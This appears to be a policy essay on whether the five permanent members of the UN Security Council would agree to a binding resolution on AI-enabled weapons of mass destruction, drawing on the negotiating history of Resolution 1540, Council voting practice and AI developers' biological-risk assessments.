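# Would the five permanent members agree to a binding Security Council resolution on AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction?

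## What a binding resolution would require and how the Council votes

The United Nations Security Council can adopt decisions that every UN member state must carry out. In April 2004 it used this power to adopt Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, traffickers and other private actors. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5), and each can block a substantive decision by voting against it. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

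The worry in 2004 was trafficking networks and badly guarded stockpiles. AI companies have since built systems that answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and governments and the companies fear that such a system could materially help someone acquire or use a weapon of mass destruction. Several authors have proposed that the Council respond as it did in 2004. Whether the P5 would let such a resolution through depends on what it would require of them and on voting rules that are less strict than the word "veto" suggests.

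### What makes a resolution binding

Many Security Council resolutions impose no obligations on states. Those that do are binding under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, in which member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Chapter VII of the Charter covers threats to the peace. Under Article 39, which opens the chapter, the Council determines whether such a threat exists and may then recommend measures or decide on them. Article 41 lists examples of measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations. The list is open-ended. It does not mention a duty to pass criminal laws, but the Council imposed one under Chapter VII in Resolution 1540.

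Article 39 sets no standard of proof, and the Council's members decide by vote whether something threatens the peace. The threat need not be a particular war or crisis. In the preamble of Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is itself a threat to international peace and security. The sponsor of an AI resolution (the state that formally submits the draft) could ask for a new finding that certain AI systems threaten the peace, or it could rely on the 2004 finding and present AI as another route to weapons the Council has already dealt with. The second option looks much easier, because no permanent member would have to concede that AI itself is dangerous.

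Whether a resolution binds states depends as much on its verbs as on the chapter of the UN Charter it is adopted under. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but the Council is only urging them when it "calls upon" or "encourages" them to act. Resolution 1540 uses both kinds of verb. A government that wanted a resolution on AI with few obligations could therefore accept the subject and bargain for weaker verbs.

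### Nine votes and no veto

Article 27(3) requires nine affirmative votes for a substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, that means all five must vote yes, but the Council has long allowed permanent members to abstain without blocking a decision. In August 1947 the British representative announced that he would abstain on a text about Indonesia and did not want his abstention to count as a veto. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates the standard handbook on the subject, the Council's Syrian president replied that this was already the accepted interpretation, and no member challenged him.

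South Africa later challenged this practice. In 1970 the Council asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and two permanent members abstained on the resolution making the request. South Africa argued that the abstentions made the resolution invalid and that the Court had no competence to answer. The Court rejected the argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It found that the Council's members, in particular the permanent ones, had "consistently and uniformly" treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption, and that UN members had generally accepted the practice. The judges wrote that to stop a resolution, "a permanent member has only to cast a negative vote".

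A resolution on AI can pass without all five permanent members voting for it. It needs nine yes votes and no permanent member voting no. If all five abstained, the ten elected members could pass it with one vote to spare. A draft also fails without a veto if any seven members do not vote for it. Five abstentions are unlikely, but one or two permanent members with doubts could abstain to avoid both endorsing the text and being blamed for blocking it.

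A permanent member that abstained would, however, have the same duties as one that sponsored the resolution, because Article 25 makes no exception for abstentions. In practice it would have less to fear than other states, since it could veto any later resolution meant to punish it for non-compliance. Before abstaining, its government would still have to consider whether it could accept the obligation at home, where its own courts, companies and legislature might take it seriously.

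### Getting AI onto the agenda

Under Article 27(2), any nine members can decide a procedural matter, such as whether to hold a meeting, and the veto does not apply. In the Council's early years, members disagreed over which matters were procedural, and sometimes held one vote on that "preliminary question" and a second on the proposal itself, according to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024). By settled practice, adding an agenda item, convening a meeting and inviting a speaker are now all procedural. Members usually agree on these in private consultations and vote only if somebody objects.

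A permanent member can lose a procedural vote. In *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and Daws (2025) counted 32 such votes up to August 2025, 19 of them on whether to adopt a meeting's agenda. On 31 January 2022, Russia and China voted against holding a meeting on the Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. Ten members voted in favour and three abstained, so the meeting went ahead. Two years later, Russia asked for a meeting on the twenty-fifth anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Three members voted in favour, none voted against and twelve abstained, so the Council did not take up the subject.

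This means that no single permanent member can keep the Council from discussing AI. A meeting on AI is therefore weak evidence that the Council would adopt a binding resolution on it, because a permanent member that could not block the meeting can still veto the resolution.

### The text of Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) has twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered paragraphs in which the Council acts. The first three contain most of the legal obligations, and each begins with "decides".

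Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring or using such weapons. Those laws must also reach people who attempt these things, take part as accomplices, or assist or finance them. Paragraph 3 moves from people to things. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons and over "related materials", and the paragraph lists four kinds:

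- measures to account for sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and police work against trafficking and brokering;
- controls on export and trans-shipment, with penalties, which extend to the money and services behind a shipment.

A note to the text defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. This excludes a government's own weapons laboratory and any contractor working lawfully for it. The exclusion made it easier for five nuclear powers to legislate, though their agreement in 2004 still took considerable negotiation. If an AI resolution used the same definition, its prohibitions would cover a terrorist cell or a lone chemist but not a defence ministry, whatever models the ministry used.

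Resolution 1540 does not mention artificial intelligence or software. In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini argues that it does not cover AI and cannot without amendment. She reasons that an AI model is not a "means of delivery" because it does not carry or disperse anything, and that states have always understood "related materials" to mean things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment.

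Her first point is convincing, but her second seems hasty. The resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that certain treaties and arrangements cover or that states have put on their national control lists, provided that they could be used for such weapons. A government that put a class of AI models on its control list could fairly argue that paragraph 3 applied to those models, at least within its own borders. Officials who work with the resolution have also addressed more than physical goods. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a German-backed initiative of 2023 that offered regulators and universities guidance on transfers of intangible technology.

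Paragraph 2 applies regardless of the tools used, so someone who tries to make a nerve agent with the help of a chatbot commits the same offence as someone who tries it with a textbook. The gap is that nothing in Resolution 1540 clearly requires a state to do anything about the companies that build the chatbot.

### Who has proposed extending it

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, called for expanding Resolution 1540 to cover AI's role in the development, spread and misuse of weapons of mass destruction, and for a governance framework to accompany it. Nicolini sets out two routes. The Council could update Resolution 1540 by adding AI to its definitions and widening the mandate of the 1540 Committee, the Council body that monitors how states carry out the resolution, or it could adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. She thinks an update would avoid some of the political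 difficulty of drafting a new text, but expects technologically advanced states to resist it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has also taken a proposal to the Council.

Nicolini's two routes differ less than they seem to, because the Council would update Resolution 1540 by adopting another resolution, which would need the same nine votes and face the same five vetoes. She is mainly concerned with weapons that contain AI, such as autonomous drones, and expressly sets aside the use of AI to help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a draft covered both subjects, the P5 would have to negotiate over military AI in their own arsenals. Limiting the draft to non-State actors and weapons of mass destruction would avoid that.

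### Four obligations, from light to heavy

Even a narrow draft could impose very different duties. A government might welcome one duty and veto another, so whether it would accept a resolution on AI depends on which duties the draft contains.

The least demanding option is to require each state to create a misuse offence, making it a crime for a non-State actor to use AI to obtain a weapon of mass destruction. If police arrested a man who had asked a chatbot to help him prepare a poison-gas attack but had not yet bought anything, for example, the state would need a law under which to charge him. The obvious template is paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, which already covers attempts and assistance, so the new offence would mostly clarify existing obligations rather than extend them. It might settle how early in the planning the crime begins, or whether a person who adapts an AI model for the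 purpose is an accomplice. It would place little burden on honest companies, which makes it politically attractive but also gives reason to doubt that it would prevent much.

A developer safeguards duty would require states to make every relevant AI developer on their territory test its models for weapons-related capabilities and guard against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, gives an example of this practice. The two products are the same model with different levels of protection. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

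The nearest precedent is the duty in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 to secure and physically protect dangerous items. The analogy is loose because an official can count canisters, but whether a model is safe enough depends on which tests are run and how hard testers try to get around the safeguards. States already differ over what "appropriate" means in the resolution, as the Stimson Center notes, and they would have more room to differ over whether a model is safe enough.

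Release control would let the state block a product altogether. Governments would have to restrict the publication or transfer of the most dangerous models, including their weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. A company whose tests showed that its new model gave serious help with biological weapons, for example, would need a licence before posting the weights online, and the government could refuse. Nicolini recommends export controls for high-risk models, and the export controls in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 provide a legal template. The burden would fall mostly on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them, so the control has to come before release, when there is likely to be the least evidence of danger.

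The most demanding obligation is international inspection, in which a UN body or another international organisation checks whether states and developers comply. For example, inspectors might visit a laboratory in California or Beijing to compare a company's test records with the model itself. Resolution 1540 has no equivalent and relies on reports from states and offers of assistance. The Stimson Center observes that the resolution does not require sanctions or other enforcement mechanisms, and that the 1540 Committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted.

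Nuclear inspection is the natural comparison, but it offers a sponsor only limited precedent. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Council backed the authority of the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify that states have declared all their nuclear activities. But those passages use the verbs "calls upon", "stresses" and "encourages", and the Council was supporting an existing agency whose inspections rest on treaties and agreements with individual states. No comparable agency exists for AI, and a binding duty to admit inspectors would go further than Resolution 1887 did.

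### The evidence for a threat to the peace

A sponsor would probably begin with developers' reports on their own products. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns making weapons of known types, and CB-2 concerns making novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Its *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June, had put the more powerful Mythos 5 in the same category, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it again concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. A sceptical government will reply that the company is assessing its own products. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September finding, notes that the finding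 depends on evaluations that need a great deal of human labour, and its reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test introduced since May 2026. A threshold finding is also a judgment about what a model could help someone do, and does not show that anyone has done it.

The best public experiment did not clearly show that AI helps novices with the laboratory work of producing a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers (filters against dangerous requests) switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five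 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could not have detected a modest effect. When the researchers later pooled the results across all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed.

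These findings are compatible. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, while Anthropic was judging models a year newer and worried most about attackers with money and expertise. We still don't know what a novice could do in a laboratory with a 2026 model, or how much a skilled team would gain from one. Neither source covers nuclear or radiological weapons, so a draft resolution on "weapons of mass destruction" would rest on evidence about biology and chemistry.

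Article 39 sets no standard of proof, so none of this would stop the Council from acting, but it would affect the bargaining. A permanent member that disliked the draft could quote 5.2% against 6.6%. The sponsor would have to reply that the models in the trial are out of date, which is true but doesn't show harm. That reply may be enough to justify a misuse offence, which would place almost no burden on lawful users even if the danger turned out to be small. Release control and inspection would impose real burdens from the first day, and governments could reasonably demand stronger proof before accepting them.

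## How the permanent members came to agree on Resolution 1540 in 2004

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, seven months after the United States requested it. For most of that time the five permanent members negotiated among themselves, and the ten elected members formally received a draft only five weeks before the vote. The negotiators let many of the successive drafts circulate outside the negotiations, so the drafts are a fairly good guide to what each of the five would accept.

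### Six months of talks among the five

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a new "anti-proliferation resolution" that would require every state to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within its borders. Two days later Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, complained to the Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years. According to *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan 2005), a history of the drafting, British officials had already circulated a paper within the European Union early in 2003 suggesting a Counter-Proliferation Committee modelled on the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee.

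*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) reports that American and British officials discussed the first versions of the resolution between themselves before bringing in the other three permanent members. Russia had its own informal draft. Accounts differ on when talks among all five began. Datan dates the first draft to October 2003, but Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* both give December. Perhaps the October text was a sketch and serious bargaining started two months later. By December, new drafts were appearing as often as every three or four days. Between 16 and 19 December the drafters placed two paragraphs, on national laws and domestic controls, under Chapter VII of the Charter. By January, Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph.

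The December drafts also contained a passage that China would not accept. It called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation. Interdicting a shipment means stopping it in transit, for instance by boarding the ship carrying it. In May 2003 the United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a loose coalition of countries that agreed to do this at sea, in the air and on land. China was wary of the initiative and doubted that intercepting suspect ships was legal.

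While the five argued over the wording, a nuclear trafficking network came to light. Abdul Qadeer Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's atomic bomb, led it. The United States and its partners had intercepted cargo bound for Libya on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The cargo included parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and investigators traced the parts to a Malaysian factory in Khan's supply chain. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that spring that Khan had confessed and that Pakistan had admitted he was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to Libya and North Korea.

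In a speech on proliferation on 11 February 2004, Bush described the interception of the BBC China as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative. He proposed expanding the initiative and urged the Council to pass his resolution quickly. The speech cannot have made China's decision much easier, because Bush was using the episode that best showed the need for a resolution to argue for the interdictions that China opposed. The February draft also still contained the word "interdict".

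On 24 March the United States submitted a draft that no longer mentioned interdiction. It instead called on states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". Reporters asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, whether he had dropped the word in exchange for China's acceptance. He did not answer directly and asked for other questions, according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004). A month later, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) that the sponsors had deleted the reference at his delegation's request.

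### What each of the five wanted and got

China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the word "interdict" was removed. This was a smaller concession than it looks, because the December passage began with "calls upon", which made it a request, and applied only as far as national and international law allowed. China would not have had to board ships or let others board its own. It seems to have objected to the Council endorsing an American-led practice. The replacement wording was vague enough for Negroponte to say that nothing in it precluded the Proliferation Security Initiative. China also wanted developing countries to keep access to technology with both civilian and military uses, and the preamble affirmed that efforts against proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation.

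The United States got most of what Bush had asked for: criminal laws, export controls and secure materials, all binding under Chapter VII. It gave up the explicit reference to interdiction and gave way on monitoring. Datan reports that American negotiators resisted any follow-up body and accepted the committee in its final form only two weeks before the vote. American officials also softened their language on enforcement. In March a spokesman at the US mission confirmed to Arms Control Today that noncompliant governments might be threatened with sanctions or military force, but in April the US deputy ambassador, James Cunningham, told the Council that the draft "is not about enforcement".

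Britain wanted the follow-up committee, which it called "the heart of a cooperative approach", and asked for it to have a two-year mandate. The draft of 24 March allowed no more than six months, but the adopted text allowed two years. Britain also wanted to keep the draft narrow, warning that too many additional issues would "risk deadlock". It largely succeeded, although it had to accept some language on disarmament.

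Russia spoke mostly about black markets and terrorism. It wanted a text that did not supersede the existing weapons treaties or obstruct legitimate trade, and a committee that would last at least a year and draw on the expertise of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It got all of this, and the March draft already contained the treaty clause, under which no obligation in the resolution should conflict with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, or alter the responsibilities of the two agencies. The clause also suited the other four permanent members, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five countries as nuclear-weapon states.

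France wanted to keep Chapter VII while reassuring governments that read it as a threat of force. Its ambassador argued for a better reporting timetable, help for poorer states, and a committee that would act unanimously when considering reports and leave all decisions to the Council. He also stressed that each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. The final text gave states six months, instead of 90 days, to submit their first report.

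All five benefited because the resolution was limited to non-State actors. Datan describes a text that began close to the Proliferation Security Initiative and narrowed into a code of conduct that the permanent members could accept. Their own programmes were still partly covered, since Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that the controls in paragraph 3 apply to all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials, including those held by governments. The five therefore accepted a duty to account for and guard their stockpiles, but no duty to reduce them.

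### The elected members and the open debate

Six countries outside the permanent five (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked the Council to hold an open debate on the draft resolution before it voted. Campaign groups that had obtained early drafts also pressed for one. Open debates on draft resolutions were unusual. The debate took place on 22 April 2004 and drew about 50 speakers, according to UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004). At its previous meeting, the Council had welcomed Libya's decision to abandon its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, in the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004).

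Almost everybody at the debate supported the draft's aim, and the complaints were about its omissions and who had written it. Germany, which held the Council's presidency in April, wanted it to mention disarmament, reasoning that terrorists cannot steal weapons that governments have destroyed. Pakistan feared that others would use the resolution to press it over its arsenal or the Khan affair. The sponsors made concessions to both, and the text the five had agreed on in March changed in several places before the vote.

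| Subject | Draft of 24 March | Text adopted on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| State support for non-State actors | "Calls upon" states to refrain | "Decides" that states shall refrain |
| Committee's mandate | No more than six months | Two years |
| First national reports | Within 90 days | Within six months |
| Disarmament | Not mentioned | Two references in the preamble |
| Weapons treaties | Important for all states to adopt and implement | Important for the states that are parties to implement |

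The five permanent members had agreed among themselves only to ask states not to support non-state groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. The wider negotiation made this an obligation. Otherwise, the elected members mostly got reassurance and more time. Datan suspects that the American and British drafters left out disarmament so that they could concede it later. They added it only to the preamble, which is not binding, and Germany said after the vote that it would have preferred it in the operative paragraphs as well.

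Pakistan, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, obtained the change on treaties and a clarification that the resolution applied only to the future. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* links the clarification directly to Khan, because it helped shield Pakistan from demands over what his network had already done. American officials also had a practical reason to settle before May, when Pakistan, the member with the most objections, was due to take over the Council's presidency from Germany.

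Russia's representative told the open debate that his country was "one of the initiators of tabling a relevant draft resolution". The United States and Britain also spoke as sponsors, as did two elected members, Spain and Romania, and France promised to become one. China did not claim to be a sponsor, and its ambassador spoke of "the sponsors" as other governments that had been willing to amend their text. China obtained a change to the draft, declined to sponsor it and voted for it. This was an alternative to a veto or an abstention for a permanent member with doubts.

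The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by fifteen votes to none.

### "Cannot legislate for the world"

States repeatedly objected that fifteen governments were making law for 191. The Council normally used Chapter VII against a particular state or in a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540 imposed general, permanent duties on all states, as Resolution 1373 on terrorism had first done in 2001. New general obligations usually come from treaties, which states negotiate and may decline to join. India's representative told the Council that such lawmaking could upset the Charter's balance between the Council and the General Assembly, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, added that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament.

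Akram also challenged the legal basis. He said the threat from non-State actors might be real but was not imminent, so it was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. He worried that a Chapter VII text that spoke of combating threats "by all means" could be read as authorizing force. This was plausible, because the United States and Britain had defended the invasion of Iraq a year earlier by reading a previous resolution in a way that other Council members disputed. Britain answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

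The objectors had the weaker legal case. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Christer Ahlström found that the restriction to specific situations comes from the Council's past practice and not from the wording of Article 39. Article 41's open-ended list does not exclude general rules either. He also records a better argument for the other side: the Charter gives the Council only a power to recommend on the general regulation of armaments, and the International Court of Justice has held that states are bound only by limits on armaments that they have accepted. But Resolution 1540 regulates private access to weapons rather than the size of national arsenals, so this argument would have more force against a resolution that limited what governments could own.

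France tried to narrow the disagreement by saying that the Council would decide that states must act, while each state would decide how. This is a fair description of the text, which leaves "appropriate" and "effective" undefined, but parliaments still lose the choice of whether to pass the required criminal laws. South Africa's representative listed hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres among the institutions that might have to adapt to the new duties.

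By Ahlström's count, most of the delegations that spoke had reservations about the procedure. India and South Africa had no vote in 2004, but Pakistan, Algeria and Brazil did, and all three voted yes.

Pakistan voted for the resolution without withdrawing its objection. *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Pakistan Mission to the UN's explanation of the vote, repeats the view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". Pakistan said that three revisions of the draft had enabled it to support the resolution, and it relied on the sponsors' assurance that they were filling a gap in the law and leaving legislation to states. Akram added that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear assets, "much less inspections".

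Algeria's representative had said at the open debate that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the Council had to respond "in an exceptional manner" because the danger was grave and urgent and no binding rules existed. He wanted governments to start work on a treaty at the same time. Brazil also accepted that there was a gap and that closing it was urgent, but it proposed to drop Chapter VII or confine it to the first three paragraphs, and asked the drafters to respect the independence of national legislatures. The Council did not accept Brazil's proposal on Chapter VII, but Brazil still voted yes. Later that year, it complained to a General Assembly committee that the resolution had failed to balance non-proliferation with disarmament and peaceful cooperation.

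These three could not have blocked the resolution, because even if all of them had voted no, twelve votes would have remained and the Council needed only nine. But they could have denied it unanimity, which the sponsors wanted because they needed 191 governments to pass laws. Pakistan in particular seems to have used this leverage to win real changes to the text.

### Why the five could afford it

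Most of the permanent members already had what Resolution 1540 required, especially export controls. At the open debate, Britain's representative said that states with strong laws and controls "may not need to take additional measures". Britain had renewed its own controls the year before, with an order under the Export Control Act 2002 that required a licence for goods including aircraft specially designed for military use. It is less clear how much new law each of the other four had to pass. But Pakistan, the most reluctant Council member, said that it could readily carry out the first three paragraphs, which suggests that any government with a nuclear programme and a functioning customs service could do the same.

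The burden of the resolution fell more heavily on countries that had neither the weapons nor the administrative capacity to carry it out. The Philippine representative said his country had "nothing to proliferate" but was taking on the same obligations as countries that did. India complained that earlier resolutions on terrorism had already led to burdensome reporting with little practical result.

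The resolution did not threaten the permanent members' own arsenals. Spain, a sponsor, told the Council that the draft would not make states with such weapons disarm any faster. The vague standards also made agreement easier. In March the US mission said that nobody had yet worked out how to judge whether a government was complying. The committee worked by consensus, so each of the five could block a finding against itself there and veto any punishment in the Council.

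### Six conditions that made agreement possible

Six conditions seem to have helped the five permanent members agree. One successful case cannot prove that any of them was necessary, and the reasons governments gave publicly in the Council may differ from their actual reasons for agreeing. The evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

There is good evidence that a shared non-State enemy helped the five permanent members agree. The United States named Al Qaeda, Britain cited Osama bin Laden's statement that acquiring nuclear weapons was a duty, and Russia recalled terrorist attacks in Moscow, Madrid and Tokyo. France spoke of "wholesale terrorism". China said less, but it too described the draft as a response to terrorism and to trafficking by non-State actors. The negotiators then narrowed the text to target non-State actors. If it had also targeted particular governments,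 some of the five would have had friendly governments to protect.

The exposure of the Khan network, often treated as the trigger for Resolution 1540, more likely hastened an agreement that was already under negotiation. Britain was promoting a committee in early 2003, and Bush requested a resolution that September. Arms Control Today dates the exposure to early 2004, while Ahlström puts it in 2003 without giving a month. In the open debate, none of the five named Khan, though the United States and Russia spoke of black markets and France of "the latest proliferation crises". The affair also made it awkward for Pakistan to resist the resolution. It is unclear whether the resolution would have covered Khan himself. Ahlström thinks his network fits the definition of a non-State actor, but Datan doubts it, because the network was so entangled with the Pakistani state that Khan might have claimed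 lawful authority.

The documents support US sponsorship more firmly than any other condition. An American president asked for the resolution, and his officials wrote the main draft, spent months persuading the other four permanent members and arranged the timetable around the Council's presidency. Britain shares credit for the idea and the committee. No one knows whether Britain could have got the resolution adopted alone if the United States had merely tolerated it.

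The evidence that the permanent members voted yes because the resolution demanded little of them is indirect, since none of them said so publicly. Britain's remark about existing laws is one piece of it. The drafting history is better evidence, because most of the provisions that would have burdened a permanent member were dropped or never included. China had interdiction removed, and disarmament appeared only in the preamble. All five could accept what remained, though one American official told Arms Control Today that "at one point or another, everybody had objected to something".

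Existing treaties dealt mainly with what states could do, and left terrorists and traffickers largely to each state's own law. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst find that the participants in the Council's meetings recognised this gap, and that even Algeria and Brazil, which disliked the Council making law for all states, gave it as a reason to act. Pakistan was the main doubter because it thought the existing treaties already covered most of the problem. The gap explains why so many governments tolerated the Council's lawmaking, but it explains less about why the five permanent members agreed, since they could have recognised the gap and still quarrelled over how to fill it.

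The evidence for **workable relations among the five** is the thinnest, because it consists mostly of the negotiation itself. The five exchanged drafts for months, took objections seriously and kept to the bargain. When the March text came back from the elected members with changes, none of the five used them as an excuse to reopen the deal. This was only a year after their bitter split over Iraq, so they evidently needed only to keep this subject separate from their other disputes, not to have good relations in general.

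## Whether that agreement lasted: counter-terrorism law and the 2022 renewal

The Council has unanimously given every state new duties to act against terrorists and other private actors in at least five resolutions, including Resolution 1540 and, most recently, one in March 2019. In November 2022, nine months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, all fifteen members voted to extend the 1540 Committee for ten years, but the vote gave states almost no new duties.

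### Four counter-terrorism resolutions, 2001 to 2019

The other four resolutions deal with terrorism. The Council adopted each under Chapter VII by fifteen votes to none, though relations among the permanent members differed greatly from one vote to the next.

| Resolution | Main new duties on every state | Relations among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1373 (28 September 2001) | Criminalise the financing of terrorist acts, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven | Unusually close after the attacks of 11 September |
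| 2178 (24 September 2014) | Criminalise travel abroad for terrorism or terrorist training, and the funding or organising of such travel | Six months after Russia annexed Crimea |
| 2396 (21 December 2017) | Obtain passenger data from airlines, build watch lists, collect biometric data | A month after Russia vetoed an extension for the investigators of chemical attacks in Syria |
| 2462 (28 March 2019) | Criminalise the funding of terrorists for any purpose, even without a link to a particular attack | A month after Russia and China vetoed an American draft on Venezuela |

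The 2014 vote is the best evidence that permanent members hostile to each other can still make law together. Although the United States and the European Union had sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, Russia voted for an American draft at a summit that President Barack Obama chaired. All five governments had citizens who had joined Islamic State or other jihadist groups in Syria and Iraq, and feared what those citizens would do on their return.

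The duties also suited the governments that had to carry them out. None of the four resolutions defines terrorism, so each state applies its own definition, and the laws it must pass give it more power over people it already wanted to arrest. Governments would find a duty to restrain their own technology companies less attractive.

Resolution 2396 comes closest to a developer safeguards duty because it obliges states to make private companies, in this case airlines, give the authorities their passengers' details in advance. But airlines already held most of those details, and the resolution did not require governments to ground any planes. A safeguards duty might require AI developers to run tests with no agreed pass mark and then hold back a product.

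For a misuse offence, Resolution 2462 is the better model. Since 2001 the Council had required states to criminalise the funding of terrorist acts. The 2019 resolution added that states must be able to prosecute someone who funds a terrorist's recruitment, training or travel, even when the funding is not linked to a particular attack. The Council thus extended its earlier law to conduct further ahead of an attack, and an AI resolution could do roughly the same with attempts and assistance under paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540.

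The Council does not appear to have imposed a comparable duty on all states since then. Resolution 2664 of December 2022 also set a general rule, but that rule loosened sanctions across the Council's regimes by exempting humanitarian aid from asset freezes.

This gap of more than seven years opened almost three years before the invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot explain how it began. Islamic State had lost the last of its territory in Syria five days before the 2019 vote, and the Council had by then legislated on terrorists' money, travel and access to weapons of mass destruction. Perhaps no government had another urgent duty to propose. The United States did veto one notable draft on terrorism in August 2020, an Indonesian text on prosecuting and rehabilitating foreign fighters. It considered the text too weak because it did not press states to take their own citizens back. The other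 fourteen members voted for the draft.

### A short extension on the second day of the war

The 1540 Committee gives a more recent test, because its mandate expires unless the Council votes to renew it. The duties in Resolution 1540 do not expire, because the two-year limit applies only to the committee (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

In 2011 the Council extended the committee's mandate for ten years and asked it to carry out two comprehensive reviews of how states were implementing the resolution, the second before the next renewal. The committee planned to start the second review in June 2020 but postponed it twice because of the pandemic. Security Council Report's *1540 Committee (Non-Proliferation): Mandate Renewal* (2022) explains that the Council allowed more time through a "technical rollover", an extension that changes only the end date.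 The first rollover, in April 2021, extended the mandate to 28 February 2022. Mexico, which chaired the committee, then proposed another, to 30 November 2022.

Russia held the Council's presidency that February. On the morning of the 25th, a day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, put Mexico's draft to the vote. All fifteen members voted for it, and the meeting lasted ten minutes. That evening Russia vetoed a draft deploring the invasion.

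Nebenzia had voted for the extension but disliked it. He told the UN Security Council's *8977th meeting* (2022) that Russia had wanted to negotiate a long-term mandate straight away and hold the review later, and that Mexico had presented it with "a fait accompli". He said Russia would accept a long mandate under which the committee went on monitoring implementation and coordinating technical help for countries that asked for it, with a new text that drew only on elements of earlier resolutions. The committee should not become "an invigilator, controller or judge", or gain powers to interfere in states' internal affairs.

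That helps explain why Russia wanted a long renewal agreed before the comprehensive review. Such a review invites other governments, companies and outside experts to say what is missing, and it tends to produce proposals for a stronger committee. If a long renewal had already been agreed, there would have been no upcoming renewal resolution to add those proposals to. The American representative told the same meeting that the United States would use the review to empower the committee's Group of Experts.

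### Resolution 2663: what the Council kept and dropped

The UN Secretary-General appoints the nine members of the Group of Experts with the committee's approval, according to Davenport (2023) in *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*. The experts also need the committee's approval for what they propose to do, and any committee member can stop a proposal by objecting. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, so each can hold up the experts' work.

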